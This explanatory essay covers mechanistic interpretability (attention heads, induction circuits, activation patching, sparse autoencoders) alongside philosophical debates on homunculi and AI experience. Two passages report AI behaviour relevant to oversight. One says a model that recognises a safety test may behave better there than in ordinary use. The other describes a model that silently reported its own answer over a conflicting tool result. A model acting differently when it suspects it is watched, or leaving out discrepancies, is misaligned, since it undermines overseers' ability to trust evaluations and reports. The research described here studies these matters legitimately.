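# How much of a language model's computation mechanistic interpretability has explained, and whether its parts are shown to be mindless

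## Transformers, their parts, and the question about them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks work. Researchers look for the internal parts responsible for a behaviour, work out what each part computes, and show how the parts together produce the behaviour. Much of this research is on language models, the networks behind chatbots, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time.

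These networks answer questions, translate, and write verse in which an early line sets up a later rhyme. People describe this in mental terms, saying that the model knew a country's capital or planned the rhyme. The networks do only arithmetic on long lists of numbers. How much of this apparent knowledge and planning have researchers traced to parts that do nothing clever, and how much is still unexplained?

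Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give two examples of a successful trace, both from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In the first, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The team found internal units that represent Texas. When they suppressed those units and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead. The model did use Texas as an intermediate step, but it also used a shortcut that skipped that step. In the second example, the model had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and changing them at that point changed which word was likely to end it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports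 similar planning circuits in other language models.

These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Estimates for the field as a whole differ widely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata wrote that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood, according to a news report on the essay, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata and Hilton are presumably measuring different things.

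### One prompt through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates how they work with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", which a model should continue with "basketball".

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works on. A token may be a word or a piece of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Suppose that here each word is one token. For each of the three tokens, the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

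That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Much of interpretability relies on this, because it lets a researcher examine what one part of the model added to the stream and remove it.

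Each layer makes two kinds of addition. Attention comes first, and it moves information between positions. An attention layer contains many attention heads working in parallel, and each head adds to the stream at position $i$ the quantity

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one, and settle where the head looks. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position up to and including $i$. It never uses later positions. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ settle what the head copies from there, and training has fixed them in advance. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that where to look and what to copy are separable, so researchers can study them one at a time. In the example, a head at "Jordan" puts its weight on "Michael" and copies over the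 first name.

The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, comes next and works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes this sum through a fixed curve to get a single number, its activation. (In many recent models the activation is a product of two such sums, one acting as a gate on the other.) The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. In Beckmann and Butlin's simplified account, MLP layers at the second position combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into the basketball player and add what the weights associate with him, including that he plays basketball. A later head carries this to the last position, where the model uses it.

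After the final layer, one more matrix turns the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "basketball" is 2 higher than the logit for "baseball", "basketball" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again for the next one.

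Training uses the same probabilities. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely, and that it does this trillions of times. Nobody writes rules about Texas or rhyme into the model. Researchers can also use the loss to test a proposed explanation of part of a network, by replacing that part with the explanation and measuring how much the loss rises.

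Researchers say that heads "look" and that layers "read" and "write". These words refer to the exact arithmetical operations given above and do not imply that a head can see. Anyone with the weights can list every multiplication in a transformer, but the list does not help anyone predict what the model will do with a new prompt or explain why it planned one rhyme and not another. Researchers want a description at a middle level, with parts larger than a multiplication and smaller than "the model planned a rhyme".

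### Neurons, features and circuits

Many neurons in transformers respond to more than one concept. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and had already found them in early work on image models. The best-known example, a neuron in a network called InceptionV1, responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons complicate the most obvious way to explain a network, which is to label each neuron with a single concept and trace the connections between neurons.

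The superposition hypothesis became the leading explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes it as the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by encoding the features in overlapping combinations of neurons. A feature here is a direction in activation space, or a learned unit, that researchers take to stand for one thing.

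Bereska and Gavves describe a toy network that shows how overlapping storage can work. It squeezes five features into two dimensions, which can be pictured as five arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart. The network stores a feature as the two coordinates of its arrow's tip and reads it back by measuring how far that point lies along each arrow. The correct arrow gives 1, its two neighbours give 0.31, and the far pair give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and turning negative results into zero, as a neuron might, leaves only the correct feature above zero.

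When two features that are not neighbours are stored together, however, both of their readings drop to zero, and the feature between them gives a positive reading even though it is absent. The trick therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at the same time. Most concepts are sparse because any one of them, such as basketball, is irrelevant to most sentences. Real models also have far more than two dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

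Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they could also have other causes. A network could have no more features than neurons and still store them along directions that do not line up with single neurons. Bereska and Gavves also mention redundancy caused by noise in training. The superposition hypothesis is now disputed. Cammarata calls it the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in a language model adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

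While the hypothesis was dominant, it shaped the tools researchers used. If neurons are the wrong units, researchers have to find the right ones. Most have tried to do so with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, that learns a large dictionary of features from the first network's activations. Even researchers who use the notion of a feature define it loosely, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that theirs "remains fuzzy".

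A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections said to carry out one task. The parts may be heads, neurons or features. The route from "Michael" and "Jordan" through the representation of the player to "basketball" would be a circuit if experiments confirmed it.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

A unit that is active whenever a text mentions basketball may still play no role in the model's answer. To test whether it does, researchers change its activity and see how the output changes. A blunt method is ablation, which replaces the activity with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on another input. Using the value from another input is usually called activation patching.

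Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why it helps to use a second prompt. A model's activity on "The Colosseum is in" carries many facts at once, including that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a layer's output could disrupt any of these. Suppose instead that a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP layer, and pastes it into a run on the Colosseum prompt. Only the landmark differs between the prompts, so any change in the answer comes from what that layer carries about the landmark.

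| Run | Logit for "Rome" | Logit for "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt, untouched | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Louvre prompt, untouched | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Colosseum prompt with one layer's output from the Louvre run | 13 | 12 | +1 |

Changing the whole prompt moves the difference by 10, from +6 to −4. The single patch moves it by 5, so this layer accounts for half the effect. "Rome" still has the higher logit, so a test that counted only right and wrong answers would have recorded no effect. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures.

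In real models, a single patch can change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues took the vector at the word "Tower", 20 layers into a run about the Eiffel Tower, and inserted it into the same layer of a run about the Colosseum. The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

Patching can identify different parts of the same circuit depending on whether it corrupts an intact run or restores a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". In an intact run, corrupting any one part (either word's starting vector, the head or the neuron) with activity from random words breaks the answer, so each part is necessary. In a run on random words, the neuron is the only part that brings "Prize" back when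 restored alone. Restoring only the head, for example, still leaves "Peace" missing.

The first experiment fails when two parts can each do the job alone, because corrupting either one changes nothing while the other still works. Real models contain backups of roughly this kind, which become active when a researcher disables the usual part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference may lower the difference by only 0.6, which makes the head look less than a third as important as it is.

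Adding up such measurements in a circuit diagram also requires assuming that a head's effect, say +0.5, stays the same after an earlier head changes. Patching one head at a time generally cannot test this assumption, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. The test requires changing the earlier head and then comparing two runs, one with the later head's output replaced and one with it held at its original value. Kadu and colleagues did this for two linked heads in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This supports the assumption for those two heads, though Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

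### Whether a part could have experiences

The question of whether a model's parts are mindless has a moral side. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will become moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for their own sake, in the near future. Philosophers disagree about which entity that would be, and Beckmann and Butlin weigh several candidates, including the model as it runs in a single conversation. Some people also worry about the components inside an AI. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Brian Tomasik imagines an AI that splits a problem among internal "research teams", which compete for computing power and get a reward for each discovery. Such components might be enough like agents to deserve concern, even if nobody ever talks to them. If researchers could break every mind-like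 part down into mindless ones, people would usually think this worry weaker, because no component would be left that could have welfare. Tomasik would probably think it weakens less, because the dialogue treats consciousness as a matter of degree with no sharp cutoff, so even a very simple process might count for a little.

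## What it takes to explain away an inner mind

In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers and psychologists worked out how to break a mind-like part down into mindless ones. They were thinking of human minds, and they wanted to answer an old complaint about theories that put something inside the head to do the thinking. Critics call such a thing a homunculus, Latin for "little man". It is a part of a system that people describe as if it had a mind that recognises, decides or understands. For example, a theory might explain how a person sees by placing an image in the brain and a homunculus in front of it. This leaves unexplained how the homunculus sees, and putting a second homunculus inside the first raises the same question again, without end.

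### From one little man to an army of idiots

In *Brainstorms*, an essay collection first published in 1978, Dennett (1981) states the complaint in its general form. Any good theory of human behaviour needs inner representations, such as images, maps or messages. But something is a representation only for a user who understands it and has goals that it serves. So every theory with inner representations also has an inner understander, which makes the theory circular or starts an infinite regress. Dennett calls this Hume's Problem, because David Hume tried to do without an inner self and had to get ideas to "think for themselves" by association.

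In 1961, the psychologist Fred Attneave offered a way to avoid the regress in a paper called "In Defense of Homunculi". According to Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017), Attneave argued that a regress follows only if the homunculus has to do everything. A theorist can move some of the work outside the homunculus, which leaves it less to do. There can even be homunculi inside homunculi, provided each has "an outer layer of functions not contained in the next smaller one". Each then has less to do than the one containing it, so the series ends.

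Nizami thinks this fails for two reasons. If every homunculus hands most of its work to a smaller one, none of them controls much. And neurons cannot sit inside other neurons, as nested homunculi would have to. Neither point seems strong. Attneave wanted each homunculus to do little, and functions can be nested like a company's departments, without one physically enclosing another. Nizami also objects that Attneave and Dennett try to build intentionality (the property of being about something) out of things that lack it. This objection is deeper, and testing it requires a worked example.

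Fodor (1968) gives a comic version of the same idea in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*. A little man in the head keeps a library, which includes a book of instructions for tying shoes. He reads out a step and sets off wheels, cogs and levers that move the hand. When a step is itself complicated, he phones a shop foreman, whose workers search the inputs for traces of shoelace or flex the fingers. In this story, the instructions explain how the shoes get tied. The little man is only a "representative pro tem" for faculties that nobody can yet describe, so the theory is unfinished wherever he appears.

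According to Dennett, a theorist who calls some event in the brain a signal, a message or a command takes out "a loan of intelligence", because a signal is useless without something that can read it. The theorist repays the loan by breaking that reader into parts that need less intelligence, then breaking those down in turn. This is called discharging a homunculus. Dennett modelled the process on how AI programmers of the time worked. To get a computer to understand questions in English, a programmer would split the task into smaller ones, such as recognising questions and telling subjects from predicates, and keep splitting until no part did anything harder than pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

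Dennett once scorned theories that replace the little man in the head, or homunculus, with a committee, but he later called that scorn "a big mistake". A committee is progress if its members are more ignorant and narrow-minded than the whole. Homunculi are a problem only when they "duplicate entire the talents they are rung in to explain". At the lowest level of the explanation, no part may have a task that requires intelligence. Dennett expected that a computer could carry out the tasks at this level, because each would be something "any fool can do".

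William Lycan developed the position under the name homuncular functionalism. Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* lists its conditions: the parts' abilities must differ from the ability they explain, they must be simpler, and the theorist must keep breaking them down until the remaining abilities are not mental at all. Lycan's 1987 book *Consciousness* adds that nature has many levels, with no single line where mind stops and machinery starts. What looks like one worker at one level is a team at the level below. Lycan also takes homunculi to be real. An accounts department still exists after someone explains how its clerks do the accounts. On this view, discharging a homunculus means explaining how it does its job, which need not remove it.

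### A complete discharge in two attention heads

If a text contains a made-up name such as "Vela Kost" and "Vela" appears again later, a language model will usually continue with "Kost", even though the name never appeared in its training. People naturally say that the model noticed a familiar name and remembered what came next. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues traced this ability to repeat earlier text in small transformers to two attention heads in different layers, a previous-token head and an induction head.

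A simplified version shows every step. The text is a start marker followed by "Vela Kost sang and Vela", and each word is one token. Suppose the residual stream has three slots at every position. One holds the current token, and the other two start empty, with one reserved for the previous token and one for the prediction. Each slot holds five numbers, one for each item in the vocabulary (the marker and the four different words). A token is written as a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else.

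The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends by position, regardless of what the words are. The stream also carries numbers that encode position, and training has set this head's query and key matrices so that the position just before gets a high score and all others get low scores, so nearly all of the head's weight falls on the preceding token. At each position, the head's output matrix copies that token into the second slot. The opening marker has nothing before it, so there the head copies the marker itself.

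The induction head works in a later layer. At the last position, its query is the current token, "Vela". Its key at each position is the note there. To compare the two, the head multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, which gives 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. It then multiplies each score by 6, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores over all positions to get its weights.

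| Position | Token | Note of the token before | Match with "Vela" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opening marker | opening marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | Vela | opening marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | Kost | Vela | 1 | 0.988 |
| 4 | sang | Kost | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | and | sang | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | Vela | and | 0 | 0.002 |

The weight on "Kost" is $e^6/(e^6+5)$, or about 403/408. The head then copies the current token from each position into the prediction slot, scaled by 10 times that position's weight. If the final matrix passes this slot on unchanged, the logit for "Kost" is 9.9 and no other logit is above 0.05, so the model gives "Kost" a probability of more than 99.9%.

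At the top level, the explanation has a homunculus, an inner agent that remembers names. One level down, two simpler operations replace it. The first records, for each word, the word that came before it. The second finds the word whose record matches the current word and copies the word it found. Both consist only of multiplication, addition, exponentiation and division. Neither operation requires knowing that Vela is a name, and the description of them leaves out nothing that they do. It also predicts that the process should work just as well on a repeated pair of nonsense syllables.

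The second clerk can be this simple because the first has already left a note at each word saying which word came before it. Without the notes, a head at the last position could find the earlier "Vela" but not the word after it, because nothing at the position of "Kost" would show that it followed "Vela". Dennett had noticed the same trade-off in the programs of the 1970s, where a more interpreted representation needed a less clever reader.

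Nizami could still object that the note is about "Vela" only to the people who drew up the table. Dennett's answer is that either such notes are representations that in effect understand themselves, or they are not real representations and a theory of intelligence can do without real ones. That seems right for completing repeated names, because there is nothing left for a further understander to do. But this is an easy example. Heads in trained models are messier, with overlapping directions instead of neat slots, and hardly anyone would have suspected a mind behind this ability. It is more tempting to suspect one behind planning a rhyme, and the simple parts involved there are much harder to identify.

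### The argument from arithmetic

A transformer's computation consists entirely of operations like these, so a short argument seems enough to show whether any of its parts has a mind.

1. Every operation in a transformer is arithmetic, and arithmetic is mindless.
2. A system whose smallest parts are mindless has no mind among its parts.
3. So no part of a transformer is a mind.

The first premise is true, but the second is false, because parts that have no minds can make up larger parts that do. A city is made of mindless atoms, but its parts also include its inhabitants, who think. The same could be true of software. If any program counted as a mind, an engineer could run it as one component of a larger program whose smallest operations would still be arithmetic.

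Someone might defend the premise by narrowing it to say that atoms can add up to a mind but arithmetic never can. That may be so, but the argument then no longer depends on the parts. It becomes the claim that no computer program could have a mind, which needs its own argument and would apply to the whole transformer as much as to any piece of it.

Homuncular functionalists don't need the second premise. Lycan thinks homunculi really exist at the middle levels. Dennett allows that people can treat each subsystem of a program as having its own specialised beliefs and desires if this helps to predict what it does. Figdor goes further and denies that the parts need to be less clever than the whole. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody finds that explanation empty. Scientists have likewise applied the same model of learning, in which a system anticipates and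 predicts, to both animals and assemblies of neurons. Figdor thinks an ability stops being mysterious once there is an exact mathematical standard for having it, and parts as well as wholes may well meet that standard. If a component of a transformer met the standard for making a decision, then by Figdor's reasoning, researchers could say that it literally decides.

This is a fair objection to the rule that parts must always be stupider than the whole. But an equation that fits a component's behaviour shows that the component predicts or decides, not how it does so. Figdor grants that such explanations can be incomplete. Anyone who wants to know how a model plans a rhyme still has to break the process into parts, whatever they call those parts.

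By construction, a transformer's lowest-level operations are mindless. Whether researchers have broken a given ability down into those operations is an empirical question, and the answer can be yes for handling repeated names and no for rhyming. Neither the construction nor such a breakdown establishes that none of the parts has experiences.

Dennett would probably reply that a decomposition only has to exist, and that nobody has to have found it. He wrote that when a computer program works, "we can be certain that all homunculi have been discharged from the theory". Transformers work, so his reply does at least rule out an understander in them that no mechanism could replace.

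Dennett's argument applies less well to the middle levels of a language model, because he was writing about programs that people design from the top down. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved coloured blocks around an imaginary table and answered questions about what it had done. Asked repeatedly for its reasons, it finally replied "Because you asked me to", which sounds like a remark from someone who understands requests. Winograd had stored that sentence for such occasions, as he explained in print. He had divided the program into parts and could point to the one that produced the reply. A transformer gets its weights from training, which doesn't produce a flow chart, so researchers know the operations but don't know most of the design.

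In a footnote, Dennett is more careful, and accepts only that a working program proves an ability to be "in principle mechanistically realizable". Inferring more takes detailed work "to say what, where and why". That seems right for transformers too. They compute by arithmetic, so it must be possible to explain their abilities through parts that have no intelligence. Until someone does, a description with unexplained boxes in the middle, which philosophers call a mechanism sketch, leaves open how intelligent the contents of the boxes are.

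### Why explained intelligence leaves experience open

Even a complete decomposition of a language model might still not settle whether it feels anything. In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a full account of how a system functions can leave this out. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. On this view, pain is the state that damage typically causes and that makes a creature cry out and withdraw. *Functionalism and qualia*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, presents two of Block's cases. In one, little people inside a robot's head carry out these roles between them. In the other, the people of China carry them out, linked by radio to an artificial body. The nation would then have a state with the role of pain, but Block doubts that the nation itself,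 as distinct from its citizens, would feel pain.

In Block's cases, each citizen has a trivial job, such as pressing a certain button when a certain light comes on. The job needs no intelligence, yet the citizen has a rich inner life. So a part can be mindless in the sense that matters for discharge, because its work can be fully described without crediting it with understanding, and still have experiences. Nobody has any particular reason to suspect that a multiplication in a computer chip has experiences, but the simplicity of its job can't be the reason for doubting it.

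Lycan thinks the gap can be closed. According to Closer To Truth's *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism*, Lycan takes consciousness to be the working of internal attention mechanisms that monitor lower-order mental states, and holds that an experience has no character beyond its functional role. If so, a complete decomposition would settle the question of experience too. The philosopher Frank Jackson was less satisfied with how Lycan dealt with the knowledge argument, on which someone could know every physical fact about colour vision and still learn something new on first seeing red. Jackson no longer accepts that argument but calls it the most forceful way to press the problem. (Lycan's attention mechanisms share little more than a name with attention heads. A head that copies a word from one position to another is not thereby monitoring the model's mental states.)

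### A direction named "evaluation awareness"

Researchers who study language models regularly use terms that presuppose intelligence and leave it to be explained later, often in the names they give to features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "evaluation awareness" for directions in the activations of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Developers care about evaluation awareness because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

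Researchers found the directions by telling the model in one prompt that it was being tested, leaving that statement out of a matched prompt, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They could then add the directions to the residual stream or subtract them while the model worked on something else. On three alignment tests in which the unmodified model showed some awareness of being tested, subtracting the directions reduced the signs of that awareness in both the model's writing and its activations, and subtracting more reduced them further.

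The direction is a difference between two lists of numbers, so it is not a homunculus. But the word "awareness" also covers what produces the direction and what uses it. Some part of the model has to detect from the details of a prompt that it looks like a test, and some later part has to change the answer as a result. The steering experiment is good evidence that later layers use the direction, but it doesn't show how. In the induction example, by contrast, a known matrix writes the information about the previous token and another known matrix reads it.

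Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set out to detect this awareness, not to break it into simpler parts, and they make no claim about homunculi. By Dennett's rule, though, the intelligence implied by the word "awareness" still has to be explained, both in whatever writes the direction and in whatever reads it. Calling it "the direction that separates prompts that announce a test from prompts that do not" would assume less, because that name describes how the team found the direction without attributing any mental capacity to the model. It would not explain the behaviour either, but readers would be unlikely to mistake it for an explanation.

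### When a copy of the model does the explaining

The same work introduces natural language autoencoders, which turn activations directly into a paragraph of English, whereas a person has to work out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and describes the method as turning those thoughts into text. In Dennett's terms, this description takes out a very large loan of intelligence, because it relies on thoughts that would themselves have to be explained by mindless parts.

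The method needs two more language models. The first, the verbalizer, has the same architecture as the model under study and starts out as a copy of it. Researchers insert one activation into its prompt, in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It gets only the description and has to reproduce the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

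$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have some connection to what the model does. The team returned to the rhyme for "grab it", this time in Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team added the difference between them to the model's own activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped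 ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the team to suspect faulty training examples. They found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

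The method is useful, but it does not explain the model's abilities without presupposing them. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model and needs most of the model's abilities to write its description. That comes close to the one kind of homunculus that Dennett ruled out, the kind that duplicates the talents it is there to explain. The reconstructor also relies on the model's abilities. Given a few sentences about a couplet and a rabbit, it can presumably use the model's own early layers to fill in much of what the sentences leave out, so a high score does not mean that the text contains everything in the activation. Language models that write short descriptions of single neurons raise a similar question.

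Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box" and warn that it could draw inferences of its own and describe structure that is not in the activation. Its descriptions also include invented details, such as a quotation that does not occur in the prompt. A reader can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but has no such check for claims about what the model suspects or intends. Broad themes are right more often than specifics, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once.

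The mental language may also come partly from the training procedure. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so the team began by training them on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. For these summaries, the team asked Opus what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where a text breaks off. A verbalizer trained this way might describe an activation in terms of thoughts even if nothing in the activation resembles a thought.

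These problems would be serious in a theory of how the model works. They matter less in a measuring instrument, which can give useful readings even if nobody understands it. But it is a mistake to treat those readings as explanations. Suppose the autoencoder describes an activation as the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The description may be good evidence that the activation carries information about tests, but it does not break the suspicion down into anything simpler, and the autoencoder cannot show which algorithm produced it.

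The team went a step further in one case, where they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and returned to it afterwards. The team then checked this with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91", active from when the model read the question, had outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

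An explanation in terms of last digits assumes much less intelligence than one in terms of a model that trusts itself over its tools, so it accounts for part of the model's apparent intelligence. But at the token where the model gave its answer, the descriptions also referred to deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. They did not trace the registering to anything simpler, so that part of the apparent intelligence remains unexplained.

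## How much sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Since 2023, researchers looking for a model's features have mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from its dictionary, but in practice the sum never matches the activation exactly. The difference is called the reconstruction error, and an explanation based on the features leaves out whatever the error contains.

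### From an activation to a few features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used in 2024. It works on one activation $x$ at a time, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer. The encoder gives every feature $i$ in the dictionary a score by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, adding a constant, and turning negative results into zero:

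$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Most scores come out as zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its score and adds the results to a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The directions make up the dictionary. If each has length 1, training adjusts them and the encoder's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a very large number of activations:

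$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total of the scores, which keeps most features inactive, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Templeton and colleagues say they don't know how to choose this trade-off, because the formula is only a stand-in for their goal of finding features that people can interpret.

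The penalty can make reconstructions less accurate, as a toy example with two-number activations shows. Suppose the dictionary has a "basketball" feature along (1, 0) and a "Chicago" feature along (0, 1). Set $\lambda$ to 2, and let the activation be (5, 2). Scores of 5 for basketball and 2 for Chicago reproduce it exactly, with a penalty of 2 × (5 + 2) = 14. Scores of 4 and 1 give (4, 1) instead, with a squared error of 2 and a penalty of 10. Training minimizes the total of error and penalty, so it leads to the less accurate reconstruction, whose total is 12 rather than 14. This effect is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed it significantly harmed their SAEs.

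Later designs avoid it. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ highest scores, so with $k = 2$ it could return (5, 2) exactly. A JumpReLU SAE sets every score below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Two ways to score a reconstruction

The first common score is variance explained, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for natural language autoencoders. It treats all directions alike, but the model may depend heavily on a direction in which its activations hardly vary.

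Suppose a model reads sentences about landmarks and has to name the city, which is always Rome or Paris. Its activations have a total variance of 100, of which 60 comes from the type of text, 30 from the position in the text and 10 from the city. An SAE that can use only two features at a time keeps the first two and drops the city, so it explains 90% of the variance. The model gives the right city a probability of 0.95 with its original activations, a loss of 0.05. When the SAE's reconstructions replace them, the model can only guess, giving each city a probability of 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.69.

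The second score is meant to catch such failures. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define loss recovered as

$$\frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal next-token loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

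However, zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In the landmark example, zeroing might make the model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The next table scores the same SAE against zeroing and two stronger baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline's loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess among 50,000 tokens | 10.82 | 94% |
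| Even guess among 100 city names | 4.61 | 86% |
| Even guess between Rome and Paris | 0.69 | 0% |

With the zeroed baseline, the SAE gets 94% even though it has lost everything the model knew about which city was right.

### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one of the largest SAEs of that year, a TopK SAE with 16 million features, on GPT-4. They trained it on residual stream activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens of text. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline in which those activations were set to zero.

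Gao and colleagues thought this score was too easy to get, so they instead measured performance by the computing power needed to train an equally good language model. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 was only as good as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4.

Both numbers can be right, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Suppose that zeroing the activations raises the loss by 10. The missing 1.8% is then a rise of 0.18, which means the model typically gives the right token about a sixth less probability. A developer may have to multiply the training compute several times to lower the loss by that much. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute can still do a great deal, so the 10% figure does not mean that GPT-4 lost nine-tenths of its abilities. But that figure comes from replacing the activations at a single layer, and replacing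 them at every layer would probably do more damage.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, and Gao and colleagues worked out by how much. They measured the squared error as a fraction of the variance, which is 1 minus variance explained. For SAEs on GPT-4 with $n$ features, $k$ of them active at a time, they fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

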